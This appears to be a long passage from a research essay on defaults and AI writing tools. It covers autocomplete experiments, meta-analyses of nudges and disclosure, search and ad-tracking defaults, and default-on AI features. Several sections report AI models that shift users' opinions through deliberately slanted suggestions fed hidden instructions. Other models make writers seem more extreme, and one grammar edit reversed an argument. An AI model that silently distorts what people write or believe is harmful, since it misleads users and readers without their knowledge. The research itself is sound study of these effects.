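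In a follow-up with 669 new writers, some saw a notice before editing and again before choosing a version. Depending on the group, the notice described changes writers tended to dislike, such as seeming more extreme, changes they tended to welcome, such as seeming clearer, or both. None of the notices reliably changed how often people edited the AI text or preferred it. Röttger and colleagues concluded that ignorance of these changes was unlikely to explain the preference. That seems a little too strong, because writers can't tell from a general notice whether AI has made their own paragraph more extreme. They would have needed the readers' ratings, which they never saw.

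Writers may also have accepted some added extremity in exchange for seeming clear and confident. Röttger and colleagues had the model produce several drafts, then used a program trained on the readers' ratings to estimate which was closest to the writer's position. Selecting that draft cut the added extremity by 55%, but the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI version fell from 59% to 49%. Writers liked seeming clear and confident, and the selected drafts had less of this effect.

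Unlike the autocomplete experiments, this experiment did not test whether the writers' own opinions changed. The readers held the mistaken beliefs, and they had the least chance of correcting them. As with the lodger whose movements trigger the thermostat, someone else had chosen the technology and nobody had told them it was there. In later tests, readers entrusted AI-assisted writers with about 1.6 pence more from a 20-pence stake, and AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further than the writers' own paragraphs did. Both effects were larger when the AI had changed readers' impressions of the writer more. A writer who likes how the text makes her look has little reason to prevent these effects.

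### From slanted experiments to ordinary products

The autocomplete experiments used models that researchers had deliberately biased, and keeping them biased took some effort. When Jakesch and colleagues placed an instruction only at the start of the text, the model tended to adopt the opinion of anyone who argued strongly for the other side, so they had to insert a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. An ordinary autocomplete may therefore mostly reinforce what people have already said. It has more opportunity to influence someone who has typed "In my view" and stopped to think.

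Even a model that nobody has given a political slant can change what people write. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use an ordinary AI model however they liked. Heavy users' essays were 68.9% more likely to remain neutral than those of people who had no AI. People chose how much to use the model, so perhaps those with no strong opinion were more inclined to let it write the essay. The heavy users did notice a change, since they rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as people who had written alone.

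Abdulhai and colleagues avoided self-selection in a second study by having models edit essays that students had written in 2021. One student argued that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks. A model asked only to correct the grammar reversed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion that America was not ready for the cars. A careful writer could catch that error by rereading the sentence, but Röttger and colleagues' participants left most AI paragraphs unedited.

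Ordinary models made essays more neutral in one study and made writers seem more extreme in another, probably because people gave the models different information. Röttger and colleagues always supplied the writer's position, which the model could then state more forcefully. When someone supplies only an essay question, the model can take any position or avoid taking one. If this explanation is right, the same product could push different users in different directions, and a survey of average opinion might miss much of its influence.

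The topics may also have made people easier to influence. Jakesch and colleagues chose social media because people had mixed views and were willing to think about it. Many of the later participants had probably never had to form an opinion on fracking or voting by felons. The death penalty is more familiar, so the effect may not be limited to obscure subjects, but someone who has campaigned on an issue for years would probably be harder to influence. Naaman told Science News that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania would be enough to flip an election, but a half-point shift on one survey question is a much smaller change than switching a vote.

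Both sets of autocomplete experiments measured opinions soon after people finished writing, so they don't show whether the shift lasts for weeks. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift they caused was probably temporary and no larger than the effect of ordinary advertising. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite studies in which the effects of talking to a persuasive chatbot sometimes lasted for weeks, but those conversations were about the issue itself, whereas most people who use autocomplete are only trying to finish an email. They also see its suggestions every day, and a single session can't show whether repetition strengthens a small shift or whether people learn to ignore the suggestions.

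## Experiments on defaults and on telling people about them

A default works by setting what happens if people do nothing, whereas autocomplete changes what people write by giving them something to read. Psychologists and economists have tested defaults in decisions about organ donation, savings, shopping and electricity. Some have also tested whether a default still works when people know what it is for.

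### Why people keep a default

The standard example is organ donation. Some European countries have an opt-out system, also called presumed consent, which treats residents as donors unless they register an objection. Others have an opt-in system, which counts only people who sign up. Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein compared the two groups of countries in 2003. The share of people who counted as donors ranged from 4% in Denmark to 28% in the Netherlands under opt-in, and from 86% in Sweden to nearly 100% in Austria under opt-out. The Netherlands, with fewer than 16 million people, had sent out more than 12 million letters asking people to register, but the rate did not change.

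These percentages don't measure willingness in the same way, because a Danish donor has signed up, while an Austrian donor has done nothing and may never have heard of the law. Being counted as a donor also doesn't guarantee a donation, since families object and doctors hesitate to rely on a default. After adjusting for differences in religion, education and transplant facilities, Johnson and Goldstein estimated that opt-out raised actual donation by 16%, from 14.1 to 16.4 donors per million people. Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum (2020), in *Does changing defaults save lives?*, also found higher rates of consent, donation and transplantation under presumed consent, but described the policy as one factor among many.

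Johnson and Goldstein also ran an online experiment, which removed the differences between countries. They asked 161 people to imagine that they had just moved to a new state and had to settle their donor status. When the default was not to donate (opt-in), 42% agreed to be donors. When the default was to donate (opt-out), 82% did. In a third group, which had to choose without a default, 79% did. Comparison with this third group shows that the opt-out default barely changed what people would have chosen anyway, while the opt-in default kept many from agreeing to donate.

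The other classic case is workplace pensions. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001) studied American employees whose company enrolled them in a retirement savings plan unless they declined. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, summarise the result as employees being "50% more likely" to participate. This could mean, for example, a rise from 40% to 60% or, if they meant percentage points, from 40% to 90%. Madrian and Shea's title, *The Power of Suggestion*, and the word "inertia" in their subtitle refer to two of the usual explanations for why defaults work.

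People stick with defaults partly because changing them takes effort. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later required a notarised statement. Keeping the default can also save mental effort, because it is easier to judge whether one option is good enough than to compare it with all the others. The effort of changing the default can't explain much of Johnson and Goldstein's online result, though, because their participants could do it with one click.

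Suggestion means that people read the default as a recommendation from whoever set it. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted the person or organisation that set them.

The remaining explanation is that people measure gains and losses from the default. Someone who already has an option sees switching as giving up its advantages, and people generally weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size. In one experiment, researchers arbitrarily labelled a policy as the status quo, and the label alone made it more attractive.

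An owner who finds the load-control setting on the default-enrolled thermostat may leave it on because switching it off takes three menus, because she assumes the electricity company knows what it is doing, or because she would be giving up a credit on her bill. An owner who has never heard of the programme also leaves it on, but without making a decision. Experiments that show people a form with a ticked box rule out this lack of awareness, although it may be the most common reason people keep defaults in embedded products.

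### How large the effect is

In a meta-analysis, Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 sets of results from 35 articles, with 73,675 participants in total. Each compared an opt-out group with an opt-in group. On average, the two groups differed by 0.68 standard deviations (d = 0.68, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83).

Standard deviations are hard to picture when the outcome is a yes or a no. For such outcomes, Jachimowicz and colleagues calculated d with an arcsine transformation, which gives more weight to a change near 0% or 100% than to one in the middle. If p₀ is the share who choose the option under opt-in and p₁ is the share who choose it under opt-out, then

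d = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₀

with the angles in radians. Anyone willing to assume a starting rate can run the formula backwards. Suppose that 40% of people choose the option when they have to opt in.

- The square root of 0.40 is 0.632, its arcsine is 0.685, and twice that is 1.369.
- Adding the average d of 0.68 gives 2.049.
- Half of that is 1.025, its sine is 0.855, and the square of the sine is 0.73.

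An average default would therefore raise the share by 33 percentage points, from 40% to 73%. The confidence interval for d corresponds to increases of 26 to 39 points. The increase depends on the starting rate, so the same d would raise 10% to 38% but 80% only to 98%. In the 38 sets of results with a yes-or-no outcome, the average difference was 27 points.

Results varied widely around this average. Of the 58 studies, 46 showed a clear positive effect and ten showed no clear effect. In the other two, people chose the option less often when it was the default. Jachimowicz and colleagues estimated that about 98% of the variation came from something other than chance differences in who took part, so a new default's effect could be far from 0.68.

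Defaults had larger effects on consumer purchases than on other decisions, by about 0.73 standard deviations. Effects on environmental choices seemed smaller, though that result was less certain. Jachimowicz and colleagues guessed that people care less about most purchases than about the environment. They found no reliable difference between laboratory and field experiments, or between choices with and without real money at stake.

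They also had two trained raters judge how much each study's design involved effort, recommendation and the sense of already having the option. Defaults had stronger effects where the raters saw an implied recommendation or an established status quo. Effort made no detectable difference, but few studies had varied how hard it was to opt out, so the analysis had little chance of detecting the effect of a requirement like Chile's notarised statement. The result is therefore not evidence that burying a setting in a menu is harmless. Even with all these factors included, most of the variation remained unexplained.

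### The dispute over nudges

A default is one kind of nudge, a change in how choices are presented that is meant to alter behaviour without banning options or changing prices much. Other nudges include reminders and comparisons of a household's electricity use with its neighbours'. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the term in a 2008 book, and governments set up "nudge units" to apply the idea.

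In *The effectiveness of nudging* (2021), Mertens, Herberz and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies of all kinds of nudges. The average effect was d = 0.45 in the first version and 0.43 in the figures that critics later discussed. They also estimated that about 15% of nudges would backfire. Small studies tended to report larger effects than big ones, which suggested that researchers and journals were more likely to publish a study if it worked (publication bias). Mertens and colleagues thought the bias was moderate and that nudges worked despite it.

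Two groups of critics reanalysed the data and got averages close to zero. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) combined several methods of correcting for missing studies, giving most weight to those that best predicted the data, and got an average of 0.04. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) tried three other corrections and got −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08.

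The table applies the conversion above to the main estimates. Some of the underlying studies measured amounts rather than yes-or-no choices, so the last column is only a guide to scale.

| Analysis | What it covers | Average d | A starting rate of 40% would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jachimowicz and colleagues | Defaults | 0.68 | 73% |
| Mertens and colleagues, first version | Defaults | 0.62 | 70% |
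| Mertens and colleagues, later figure | All nudges | 0.43 | 61% |
| Maier and colleagues, corrected | Nudges that restructure the options, including defaults | 0.12 | 46% |
| Maier and colleagues, corrected | All nudges | 0.04 | 42% |
| Szaszi and colleagues, lowest correction | All nudges | −0.01 | 40% |

Maier and colleagues' title is stronger than their overall result. In their test, the data fitted an average effect of zero about as well as an average effect above zero, so it remained unclear whether nudges work on average. They found strong evidence against an average effect for nudges that only provide information. Both groups of critics wrote that effects varied from study to study and that some nudges might work.

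Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn doubted that any average was worth calculating. In *Meaningless Means #1* (2022), on the blog Data Colada, they looked up the studies with the most extreme results. The largest effect on food choices, d = 3.08, came from a cafeteria where customers ate more pasta on days when it served 50% larger portions. Barbara Rolls, one of the study's researchers, told them that it had nothing to do with nudging. The smallest effect came from an experiment that moved vegetarian dishes to their own section of a menu. People ordered them less, as the experimenters had expected, but the meta-analysis counted this as a nudge that had backfired.

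The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack addressed the argument in *What is the Effect of Nudging?*, a September 2026 post on the blog Replication Index. About 91% of the published effects were positive. The correction models assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, so a centre near zero implies that many negative results went unpublished. Schimmack pointed out that the same data would appear if most nudges did very little, a few did a lot, and hardly any backfired. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Under either one, some effects are large even though the average is near zero.

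Schimmack used the critics' own models to estimate the average size of the truly positive effects, and got 0.44 from one and 0.26 from the other. These figures are less impressive than they look because they leave out the negative effects. In a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, the positive half averages 0.40, even though half of the nudges do the opposite of what their designers wanted. An official who can't tell beforehand which half a new nudge belongs to should expect an average effect of zero. Schimmack's argument that researchers should find out which particular nudges work is stronger.

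DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided most of the guesswork about missing studies by obtaining every trial that two of the largest American nudge units had run, 126 in all, covering 23 million people. Nudges raised take-up by an average of 1.4 percentage points in these government trials, compared with 8.7 points in a sample of trials from academic journals. They attributed about 70% of the difference to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to the kinds of nudge tested. Even a 1.4-point gain can justify changing a letter when the change costs almost nothing.

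### What is left for defaults

None of the low averages is an estimate for defaults alone. Maier and colleagues' closest figure is 0.12, for nudges that restructure the options, a group that also includes changes to the range of options. Its uncertainty interval runs from 0 to 0.43, which is compatible with anything from no effect to a rise from 40% to 61%. Maier and colleagues described the evidence for this group as undecided. Szaszi and colleagues named defaults as an exception to their scepticism, citing the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues.

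These papers are not entirely independent. Johnson and Goldstein both worked on the organ donation study, Goldstein also signed the letter from Szaszi and colleagues, and Johnson was an author of the default meta-analysis. The meta-analyses of defaults presumably share many studies too, so the agreement between their estimates of 0.68 and 0.62 is weaker confirmation than it seems.

A better reason to treat defaults separately is that a standard check for missing studies, called trim-and-fill, raised the average effect for defaults but lowered it for nudges in general. The check finds gaps in the pattern of results and estimates what would fill them. When Szaszi and colleagues applied it to nudges in general, the average fell from 0.43 to 0.08. When Jachimowicz and colleagues applied it to defaults, the average rose from 0.68 to 0.80, as if studies with large effects were missing. Simmons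 and his co-authors plausibly suggested that such studies are missing because researchers don't bother to test defaults whose effects everybody expects. Checks of this kind are unreliable when results vary as much as these do, so 0.80 is no better an estimate than 0.68, but the result does count against the idea that published default effects are mostly an illusion.

The Canadian electricity experiment also supports the view that defaults have an effect. Cuts that the utility made unless households objected saved far more than cuts that households had to make themselves. A new default will therefore probably raise take-up, perhaps by tens of percentage points, but nobody can predict the amount well without trying the default.

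### Do defaults work best in the dark?

In 2009 the philosopher Luc Bovens wrote that nudges "work best in the dark". He also thought that most nudges were acceptable only if people could detect them and keep control of their own behaviour, so his remark implied a trade-off between honesty and effectiveness. *Choice Without Awareness* (2013), by N. Craig Smith, Goldstein and Johnson, discusses the ethics of defaults. Michaelsen writes in *Transparency and nudging* (2024) that researchers often describe defaults as non-transparent, and cites that paper as an example.

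Explanations for default effects lead to different predictions about whether telling people about a default weakens it. A notice such as "we ticked this box for you" does not make the box easier to untick. It could make the implied recommendation clearer, which would strengthen the default if people trust whoever set it and weaken it if they don't. People may also resent the attempt to steer them and choose the other option to assert their freedom.

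In an experiment reported in *Managing Defaults*, Steffel, Williams and Pogacar offered people hot chocolate that came with or without whipped cream by default. Some people saw a sign explaining why. When the default was no cream, the sign said that people tend to choose the default and that the aim was to get them to choose a healthier drink. Most people took whichever version was the default, and the sign made no difference.

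In another of their experiments, people chose energy-saving features for an imaginary flat. The landlord had preselected the features either to help the environment or to get a tax break. People considered the default more ethical, and were more willing to deal with the landlord again, when the landlord explained it before they chose rather than afterwards. This was true even when the motive was the tax break. A company that hides a default therefore takes some risk with its reputation, and in most of these experiments hiding it would have gained nothing.

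Steffel and colleagues think disclosure fails to weaken a default because people don't know how to stop using the default as their reference point. The warnings about slanted autocomplete may have failed for a similar reason. Asking people to list reasons for preferring each option did reduce the default's influence. But people may also keep a disclosed default because they are content with it. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, concludes that a nudge's effect depends on whether the person already wanted the option, not on disclosure. That would explain the null results even if no one was trying to resist.

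### The pooled evidence on disclosure

*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) pooled 117 effects from 23 publications, with 15,855 participants. Each publication compared the same nudge with and without an explanatory message. About 88% of the effects came from defaults, so this average, unlike most averages over nudges, mainly reflects defaults.

Disclosing the nudge did not reduce its effect on what people chose. In the main analysis, people followed the nudge slightly more often when they could read about it (a difference of 0.12 standard deviations, confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23). On the scale used above, that difference would raise 40% to 46%. Disclosure did not clearly change people's opinions of the nudge or of whoever had set it.

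There is little reason to believe that disclosure strengthens a default. Two corrections for publication bias moved the estimate slightly below zero, while another raised it to 0.40. The positive result also disappeared when Bruns and colleagues kept only the studies that included a group with no nudge. Such a group matters because a message can influence people by itself. In one experiment Michaelsen describes, the disclosure message had a somewhat larger effect than the default it disclosed.

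Many of the messages would be hard for a participant to ignore. In the most common task, the default is to answer extra survey questions without pay. This helps the researcher, who wrote the message and also approves the participant's payment. One message told participants that accepting the default would "guarantee that we will be able to accomplish our research objectives". A utility that told customers about its load-control programme would not have this kind of influence over them.

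The evidence against Bovens is therefore weaker than 117 effects might suggest, although it still points towards no large loss. One of the bias-corrected intervals extends down to −0.27, so the evidence doesn't rule out a fall in the share keeping a default from 73% to 60%. A fall of that size would matter to a company or a government.

One study did find a loss of about that size. Michaelsen reports that Gråd, Erlandsson and Tinghög (2021) gave participants a 50-cent bonus and made donating part of it the default. Without disclosure 62% donated, and with disclosure 50% did, a difference of about 0.24 standard deviations. Michaelsen found no other experiment on defaults with real consequences that reported a drop. Each of the study's comparisons had a little over 300 people, so a 12-point drop is only just distinguishable from chance, and one such result among so many studies could easily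 be due to chance. Or disclosure may matter when the default costs people something and benefits somebody else. In an experiment by Steffel and colleagues with imaginary choices, disclosure reduced the choice of luxury features in a flat but not of environmentally friendly ones, which gives a little support to this second explanation.

The stakes were low in almost all of these experiments. Most participants risked a few minutes, a small bonus they had just received, or nothing. Bruns and colleagues counted only two field results, both about food. Michaelsen also describes field studies of food, but they mostly tested product placement and messages about what other people choose. Among the studies with real choices, Michaelsen lists one field experiment on a disclosed default, by Steffel and colleagues, which was also about food. Choices about food, such as whether to have whipped cream,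 are a weak basis for predicting what people will do about a pension or a microphone.

### How many people noticed

These experiments compare people who received a message about a default with people who did not. Receiving the message is not the same as knowing about the default, because some participants notice the default without help and others ignore the message.

Michaelsen collected the few available figures on how many people notice defaults and disclosures about them. In one study, 71% of students noticed a default that nobody had pointed out to them, and most of them recognised it as an attempt to influence them. In two experiments by van Rookhuijzen and colleagues (2023), about a third of participants noticed that an option had been preselected. A message pointing it out raised the share to almost 60%. In several other studies, about half the participants or fewer could answer a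 simple multiple-choice question about the disclosure they had just seen.

An experiment can miss a large effect of awareness if its message makes few additional people aware of the default. The average default raises take-up from 40% to 73%. Suppose that knowing about the default would halve this effect, to about 17 points. If a message raised the share of people who notice the default from 33% to 60%, it would inform only 27 people in every hundred, and take-up would fall by about 4.5 points, to 68.5%. An experiment with 300 people would usually miss a drop that small, and the researcher would report that disclosure made no difference. Michaelsen mentions some indications that people known to be aware of a default choose much as others do, but few studies have checked.

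Even the participants who noticed nothing knew more than many owners of embedded products, because they had a form or a screen in front of them and knew that they were making a choice. The message added awareness of influence by explaining that the ticked box might affect them. A notice to an owner whose utility had enrolled her thermostat without her noticing would add awareness of presence, because she would learn that the programme exists and that she can leave it. If many owners left after reading such a notice, it would mean that the default had depended on their not knowing about it. An experiment with a ticked box on the screen could not have revealed this.

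## Products in use: what happens when features are on by default

When a company turns on a new feature for everyone and only 5% of customers turn it off, the company cannot tell from that figure how many of the other 95% are happy with it. Some may be. Others may not know that the feature exists, may have looked for the setting without finding it, or may have meant to change it and forgotten.

Researchers can separate these explanations by intervening. If they show people the setting, help them use it and ask them to choose, ignorance and difficulty no longer explain the choice, so anyone who keeps the feature presumably wants it. If they reverse the setting and leave people alone, those who never change it back have either come to like the new setting or stopped thinking about it, and a questionnaire can help tell which. Paying people to switch shows how much they care.

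### Paying people to leave Google

In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues did all of this with American desktop users in spring 2024. For two months, a browser extension recorded which search engine people used. The analysis covers the 1,461 people who kept the extension to the end, about 96% of whom started out using Google.

One group of Google users had to choose a default search engine and got step-by-step help setting it. A second group could earn $10 by making Bing their default for two days, and then got no instructions for changing back. People in a third group could earn $1, $10 or $25 by using Bing for two weeks, after which they had to choose a default again. A control group read instructions about bookmarks.

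Only 1.2% of the Google users who simply had to choose a search engine switched to Bing. More than half of Google users had said they used it partly because it was the browser's default, yet nearly all of them kept it when switching was easy. The default was therefore keeping few of them from a search engine they preferred. Among the few Bing users, 14% switched to Google when they had to choose.

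However, when Google users were offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 58% switched, and a third of the switchers kept Bing after the payments stopped and they had to choose again. Their opinion of its quality had risen by about 0.6 standard deviations. So a default can produce the preference that seems to justify it, because someone who has only used Google will sincerely choose Google. Researchers can't detect this by asking people what they want unless those people have tried the alternative.

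In the group with the two-day offer, 81% accepted. Bing's share of these people's searches fell to 66% after a week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. When Allcott and colleagues asked some of those still using Bing why they had stayed, 38% said they preferred it and 42% said they had forgotten to change back or that it was too much effort.

Allcott and colleagues estimated that 34% of users were permanently inattentive, meaning that they stay with whatever default they have. A rough calculation shows where such a figure comes from. Counting everyone in the two-day group, including those who refused the money, Bing had 73% of searches during the paid days and later settled at 40%. In the group that had to choose again after two weeks, it settled at 22%. Suppose that attentive people end up at 22% and inattentive people stay at 73%. Then a group in which 35% are inattentive would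 end up at the observed level:

0.35 × 73% + 0.65 × 22% ≈ 40%

This version probably slightly overestimates inattention, because fewer people accepted two weeks of Bing than two days, so fewer could find out that they liked it. The full model's estimate of 34% has a confidence interval of 20% to 41%. The study lasted two months, so "permanently" may be too strong.

The inattentive people had changed the setting themselves, and participants ran about 11 searches a day, which constantly reminded them which search engine they were using. Owners of thermostats enrolled by default didn't make the change themselves and don't get such constant reminders, which suggests that inattention could be more common among them. But many participants hardly cared which search engine they used. A $1 payment was enough to move 31% of searches to Bing for two weeks. People may be quicker to reverse a setting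 that bothers them, if they know about it.

Allcott and colleagues also simulated other arrangements. Asking Chrome users to choose a search engine when they install the browser would raise Bing's share by only 1.3 percentage points. Making Bing the default in every browser would raise it by 39 points, but would cost consumers an estimated $73 each per year, because many people who strongly prefer Google would never switch back. Starting everyone on Bing and asking them to choose later would cut Google's share by 15 points and leave consumers about as well off as before.

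The participants were younger and better educated than American adults in general, and the study did not test phones, where settings may be harder to change. Microsoft supplied data for another part of the paper, three of the researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and a fourth had consulted for Google in litigation.

### When iPhone apps had to ask

Google users mostly kept their default when asked about it, but many iPhone owners did not. Each iPhone has an advertising identifier, a number that lets companies link the device's activity across apps. Until April 2021, an app could read this number unless the owner had found and turned on a setting called Limit Ad Tracking. Apple then required apps to ask permission in a standard pop-up before reading it.

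*Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage* (Kraft, Skiera and Koschella, 2023) analysed records of billions of advertisements shown in 19 countries. In the United States, the share of advertising traffic that companies could track on Apple devices fell from 73% to 18%.

The 18% is the share of traffic that can be tracked, not the share of people who said yes. Traffic is trackable only if the user is an adult, has not blocked all such requests in the phone's settings, is using an app that asks, and agrees. In an invented example, if 80% of traffic comes from adults who allow requests, apps ask half of them, and 45% of those asked agree, then only 18% of traffic is trackable, although nearly half the people who saw the pop-up accepted it.

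Estimates of how many people agree to tracking vary widely. *Apple gets 4% US opt-in rate under ATT*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reported early figures of 4% in the United States and 12% worldwide from the analytics company Flurry. A later IAPP item, *Apple's ATT opt-in rates at 25% overall*, reported figures from Adjust of 16% in May 2021 and 25% in 2022. Knowles (2025), in *Marketers embrace privacy, with 50% of users opting into tracking*, reported 50% from AppsFlyer. All three companies serve app developers and advertisers. Each has data only from apps that use its software, so the figures don't form a trend.

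Even if AppsFlyer is right, half of users refuse when an app asks. Before the change, at most 27% of American traffic was untrackable, and that included children's. Many people had therefore left tracking on without wanting it. No one can tell from the change how many of them hadn't known about tracking and how many hadn't got round to stopping it, because the pop-up both told people about tracking and saved them the search for the setting. Its wording may also have encouraged refusals, since it asks whether an app may "track" the user and doesn't mention that advertising pays for free apps.

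The main argument for the old default is the advertising revenue it brought in. Advertisers paid 51% more to reach a trackable user, and Kraft and colleagues estimated that app publishers' advertising revenue from American Apple users fell 21%. Koschella runs an advertising technology company, so he had an interest in the result.

### Searches that end at the summary

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses browsing data from 900 American adults who let researchers record their activity during March 2025. About 18% of their 68,879 Google searches produced an AI summary. People clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of pages with a summary, compared with 16% of those without one.

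Some of this difference probably comes from what people were searching for. Only 8% of one- or two-word searches produced a summary, compared with 53% of searches of ten words or more, and questions produced them especially often. Someone who types the name of a shop usually wants to visit its website, while someone who asks how long to boil an egg might have found the answer on the results page even without AI. The researchers also reran the searches in April to see which ones produced summaries, so they could not be certain what each person had seen in March. An experiment that hid the summaries from randomly chosen users would avoid both problems.

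People clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits, although 88% of summaries cited at least three sources. The true click rate may be lower, because the researchers counted a click towards the summary if the link appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results.

Rarely opening the sources behind a search summary may reflect automation bias for some searches. But opening a source to confirm the boiling time of an egg probably isn't worth the effort, and a person who already half knows the answer has less need to check. Almost never opening a source would be much more worrying for questions about drug doses. The published percentages don't separate these cases or show how often the summaries were wrong.

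### AI in email, messages and training data

Companies were adding AI to products people already used for other purposes well before 2025. By May 2024, Meta AI was in Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, and Fortune (2024) reported that no single button turned it off. Briceño (2025), a reporter for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, explained which AI features were on for American users in late 2025 and how to turn them off. A Google help page gives the defaults for other countries.

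| Feature, as of November 2025 | Who had it on | How to turn it off |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail's "smart features", which use the content of emails | Americans by default. It was off by default in the European Economic Area, Japan, Switzerland and the UK | In Gmail's settings, with separate controls for other Google products |
| Meta AI in Facebook, Instagram and Threads | American users | Not possible |
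| Meta AI in WhatsApp | American users | In the advanced privacy settings of each chat |
| LinkedIn's use of profiles and public posts to train AI | Some American members, from 3 November | "Data for Generative AI Improvement", under data privacy |

A count of users could show more about what people want for some products in the table than for others. Nobody can turn off Meta AI in Instagram, so the number of people who have kept it doesn't indicate whether they want it. Gmail has a switch, but it covers many features, including sorting messages into categories and suggesting wording. A person who dislikes the AI but relies on the sorting might leave everything on.

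Google began rolling out free AI summaries of email conversations to all Gmail users on 8 January 2026 and made its tool for drafting emails free, according to TechRepublic's *Gmail Enters the Gemini Era With AI-Powered Inbox Overhaul*. Only paying subscribers could ask questions about their whole inbox.

Several widely shared warnings about these products were false. In November 2025, a post on X with 1.6 million views claimed that Meta would start reading people's direct messages on 16 December and feeding them into AI. Briceño found that under the new policy, Meta would use people's conversations with its chatbot to choose the content and advertisements they saw. Meta does train AI on public posts, but told PolitiFact that it doesn't train on private messages. The post also told people to opt out with a form that only reports personal information in the chatbot's answers, so anyone who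 followed this advice could have believed they had changed a setting that doesn't exist.

Other posts claimed that Google had given its AI access to every email. Briceño found that Gemini Deep Research, the new tool behind one of these claims, could use Gmail only after the user gave permission. The security company Malwarebytes had also suggested that Google might use emails for training, but corrected itself two days later in *Gmail can read your emails and attachments* (2025). In a statement reproduced in BGR's *Google Does Not Read Your Gmail To Train Gemini AI Models*, Google said that it had not changed anyone's settings and did not use Gmail content to train its Gemini model.

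The correction also caused confusion by repeating Google's position that people have to opt in to the smart features. That is true in Britain, but Briceño found that the features were on automatically in the United States. A Californian lawsuit separately alleges that Google gave Gemini access to private messages by default in October 2025. A security company misread these settings twice in one article, so ordinary users can hardly be expected to get them right.

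Microsoft's Copilot can be hard to remove. In June 2025, an anonymous user wrote on Microsoft's support forum that Copilot kept appearing in Notepad and Paint after they had uninstalled it and disabled it in the Windows registry. Replies in the thread, *Copilot keeps showing up in microsoft apps*, offered partial fixes, and one acknowledged that Windows had no universal switch for AI. This user knew about the feature, disliked it and still had it after trying to remove it, though a single complaint can't show how common the problem is.

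Chatbot companies also use defaults to collect training data. The University of Michigan's *AI Privacy News Roundup* reports that in August 2025 Anthropic began requiring users of its chatbot, Claude, to opt out if they did not want the company to train on their conversations. If they did not opt out, Anthropic would keep their data for five years instead of 30 days. According to a Stanford report cited in the roundup, nearly all leading AI developers train on conversations by default.

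### A lost dog and a pirate

Occasionally a default-on feature becomes widely known. Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, began rolling out Search Party to outdoor cameras in the United States in late 2025. When someone reports a missing dog, nearby cameras use AI to look for it. If a camera finds a possible match, its owner gets an alert and decides whether to share the video. Ring's founder, Jamie Siminoff, told customers by email that they could turn the feature off, but a reporter for The Verge found it already on for all of her cameras, according to Techdirt's *Ring’s Super Bowl Ad Generates So Much Backlash*.

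Search Party drew a large public reaction in February 2026, after Ring advertised it during the Super Bowl. The German broadcaster DW put the game's audience at nearly 125 million. Many viewers thought Ring's network of cameras could search a neighbourhood for a person as easily as for a dog. Ring soon cancelled a partnership with Flock Safety, a company that sells surveillance technology to police. But the Associated Press's *Amazon's Ring decides maybe partnering with a police surveillance firm* (2026) noted that Search Party was unrelated to Flock. The Flock integration had never launched, and Search Party kept running after the partnership was cancelled.

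On 7 July 2026, Meta released Muse Image, an image generator that let people tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person in a picture. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reported that Meta did not notify the people depicted, who had to opt out if they objected. According to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown*, a CNET reporter put a colleague's face on a pirate in less than a minute, and the colleague didn't know until someone told her. On 10 July, Meta added a note to its *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) saying that the feature had "missed the mark" and was no longer available.

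People learned of both features by being told about them, not because something broke. Ring's customers learned of Search Party from an email, which couldn't reach the neighbours who walk past their cameras. The wider public learned of it from an advertisement. Instagram users learned of the tagging feature from Meta's announcement, the press and each other. WIRED described viral videos in which creators explained how to opt out, one of which had more than 3 million views.

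Both features were also easier to picture than a setting that lets software analyse email, because people can easily imagine a camera scanning the street or a stranger playing with a photograph of their face. Instagram's critics also included organisations with money at stake. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA told its members to opt out, and the talent agency CAA demanded that Meta ask for consent first. Actors make a living from their faces, so like the Soweto residents who knew their water meters in detail, they had a reason to pay attention.

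These cases can't show how often people notice default-on features, because a feature that nobody notices doesn't make the news. A public outcry also doesn't mean that people understood the feature. The false warnings about Gmail and Meta's messages also spread widely, and Ring's critics got a partnership cancelled before it had shared anyone's video.

### Why companies don't ask first

One argument for turning Search Party on for everyone is that it saves camera owners work. Without it, The Verge's reporter explained in *Ring’s new Search Party feature is on by default*, an owner would have to see a message about a missing dog, look at the dog's picture and then check the camera's footage. Siminoff told her that the AI looks for the dog and alerts the owner to a likely match, and the owner can then decide whether to share the video.

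A stronger argument for having the feature on by default is that it helps other people. A search works only if many cameras take part, and it benefits the dog's owner rather than the cameras' owners. Many people who would gladly help a neighbour might never open a menu to volunteer. Ring claims to have helped bring home more than a dog a day, according to Tom's Guide's *Ring will help you find a lost dog*. But the same argument would justify enrolling cameras in almost any search, and the people who walk past them have no say in whether they are enrolled.

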